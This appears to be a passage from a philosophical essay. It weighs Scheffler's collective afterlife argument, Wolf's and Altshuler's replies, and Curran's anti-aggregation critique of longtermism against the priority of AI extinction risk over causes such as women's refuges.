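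The conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal claim. Scheffler thinks people tacitly accept the other two, because they wouldn't be satisfied with a drug that made them falsely believe humanity would survive. But he allows that they could be mistaken, especially about intellectual work.

If Scheffler is right, people who work on the older concerns have their own reasons to prevent extinction. A historian wants future readers, and a campaigner for equal pay wants the next generation of women to benefit. These reasons don't depend on Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives or on any theory about total welfare. Scheffler calls it good fortune that people have more control over humanity's survival than over their own, and suggests that they act on climate change and nuclear proliferation.

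However, survival matters in this argument largely because of the other things people value. If everyone gave up scholarship, justice and family life to prevent extinction, they would lose much of what they wanted to save. A short interruption could still make sense, as it can in a war, but nobody knows when the danger from AI will end.

Scheffler says he would rather die sooner and have humanity survive than live longer as the only person left. The philosopher Niko Kolodny suggested a harder choice to him, in which you could live to old age among other people, but humanity would die out when you died. Anyone who would still choose the shorter life cares a great deal about humanity's survival. But this choice is between certain survival and certain extinction, so it doesn't show how much people should give up to reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100,000.

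The people in Scheffler's examples know that the end is coming, so his conjecture supports the grim version of undercutting only for people who are nearly certain of disaster.

In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler accepts that people's projects depend on humanity's future but questions what Scheffler infers from this. Scheffler says that people carry on quite happily although they know they will die, but would lose heart if humanity were about to die out. He concludes that in this respect they care more about the survival of strangers than about their own. Altshuler objects that this compares death at some point in the future with imminent extinction. People who learn that they will die soon often abandon projects too. People also choose their projects knowing that they are mortal, and can take on more than a lifetime's work because others will continue it.

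Altshuler also suggests that protecting the African rhino from humans might become more urgent in a world without births. People would only have to protect the rhinos until the last humans died, so they could complete the project and the rhinos would outlive them. If the asteroid were coming instead, there would be little point. Whether a project is still worth pursuing when people expect extinction therefore depends partly on how the extinction would happen.

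### Susan Wolf's reply

The philosopher Susan Wolf, whose response appears in Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife*, doubts that people would be right to lose heart at the news that the end was near. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she expects the news to be disorienting at first, but sees no good reason why people shouldn't eventually "snap out of it". They could still "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other".

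Wolf and Scheffler both discuss Alvy Singer, the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. His doctor tells him this won't happen for billions of years. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were due soon after his own lifetime. Wolf thinks he would still have time to do some useful homework.

Wolf is most convincing about care for other people. Patients in the last generation would be in as much pain as any before them, and Scheffler agrees that relieving it would matter. She is less convincing about projects whose benefits all lie in the future, because a cancer programme that needs thirty years would not help people who have ten years left. Art and scholarship are harder to judge. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thinks that painting a marvellous picture could satisfy an artist even if nobody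 would be left to admire it. Altshuler doubts that Frankfurt himself would write philosophy on a desert island that would sink soon after his death.

Nobody has good evidence about how people would react to certain extinction. Lewis's besieged mathematicians and condemned philosophers seem to support Wolf, but they expected the world to go on without them, so they weren't in the position Scheffler describes. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wolf improves the debate by asking how people ought to react. If people should go on seeking knowledge and helping each other even when extinction is certain, they have even more reason to do so when it is only possible.

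### One person's complaint

Wolf's reply still doesn't answer outweighing. A stronger reply rejects the way the reprioritisation argument adds up good and harm.

Suppose a doctor can either save one person from paralysis or cure many people of mild headaches. If only total welfare matters, curing enough headaches must outweigh preventing the paralysis. Many philosophers reject this conclusion. They compare individuals' complaints one at a time, and the person facing paralysis has a far stronger complaint about being passed over than anyone with a headache. However many people have mild headaches, no one suffers the combined pain. Less strict versions of this view allow people to add up complaints of similar seriousness. Saving a thousand people from losing a leg might then outweigh saving one life, but curing any number of headaches would not.

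The philosopher Emma Curran applies this reasoning to longtermism in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022). She argues that future people, however many there are, typically have only extremely weak claims to be helped by work to prevent catastrophes.

One way to measure the strength of a person's claim to help is by how much the help would improve their prospects, judged before the outcome is known. The hypothetical grant of $1 billion for AI safety gives each living person an extra one in 100,000 chance of surviving. Suppose the same money could pay for refuges, and a place in one cuts a woman's risk of being killed by her partner from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Her gain is 4,000 times what anyone gains from the grant. A theory that doesn't add up tiny improvements across people implies that the donor should fund the refuges, even if the grant would save more lives in expectation.

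Claims can also be measured by what happens to people in the end, which makes small risks look more serious. If a factory exposes a hundred million people to separate risks of one in a million, about a hundred of them will lose their lives. But extinction would kill everyone together, so the grant will almost certainly save no one. Curran argues that future people's claims are weak on this measure as well. If extinction prevented those people from ever existing, it is also unclear whether they could have a complaint about it.

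People alive today are in a different position. If AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone within ten years, each of them faces the same risk of death as the woman who needs a refuge. That risk is serious for each person, even without counting the risk to others. Each of them could complain to a company that imposed it without their consent, and a complaint against someone who creates a danger is usually stronger than one against a stranger who fails to reduce it.

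Suppose that a pause in AI development would cut the risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Every living person would gain as much as the woman gains from her place in the refuge. Because these claims are equally strong, even someone who refuses to add up trivial benefits can choose the option that helps more people, and a pause would help 8.2 billion. Legislators who refuse to add up small risks therefore still have no excuse to ignore AI, if the danger is that large and a pause would reduce it that much. But a donor who refuses to add them up has a reason to prefer refuges to a grant that barely changes anyone's chances.

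Four thousand grants like this one, if their effects added up, would also cut everyone's risk by four percentage points. Yet if every donor followed this donor's reasoning and rejected a grant because its effect was too small, they would all still face the full danger. People who hold this view could judge the whole programme of grants instead, but then they need a way to decide which programme a single gift belongs to.

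### How much may be set aside

The town on Lewis's dangerous coast may train lifeguards, buy boats and ask volunteers to risk their lives, but it may not close its school and its refuge until everyone can swim. That would wrong the children and women who depend on them and take away some of what people hope to enjoy after they are rescued. Similarly, even a high risk of extinction from AI wouldn't entitle a police force to ignore violent men because its officers could do more good elsewhere, or a country to give up history and music until superintelligence was safe.

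None of these writers says exactly how much people may set aside. Lewis accepted that a war could take most young men away from their studies, so the limit may allow very large changes. It also doesn't settle most ordinary decisions. A foundation that moves a tenth of its budget to AI safety hasn't abandoned literature or women's safety, but the worth of those causes doesn't determine whether it should have moved a twentieth or a half instead.

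To decide how to spend its remaining £10,000, the town has to find out what each option would achieve. It should probably buy books if it has nine good lifeboats and no library, but if it has a library and one leaking boat, it should mend the boat.
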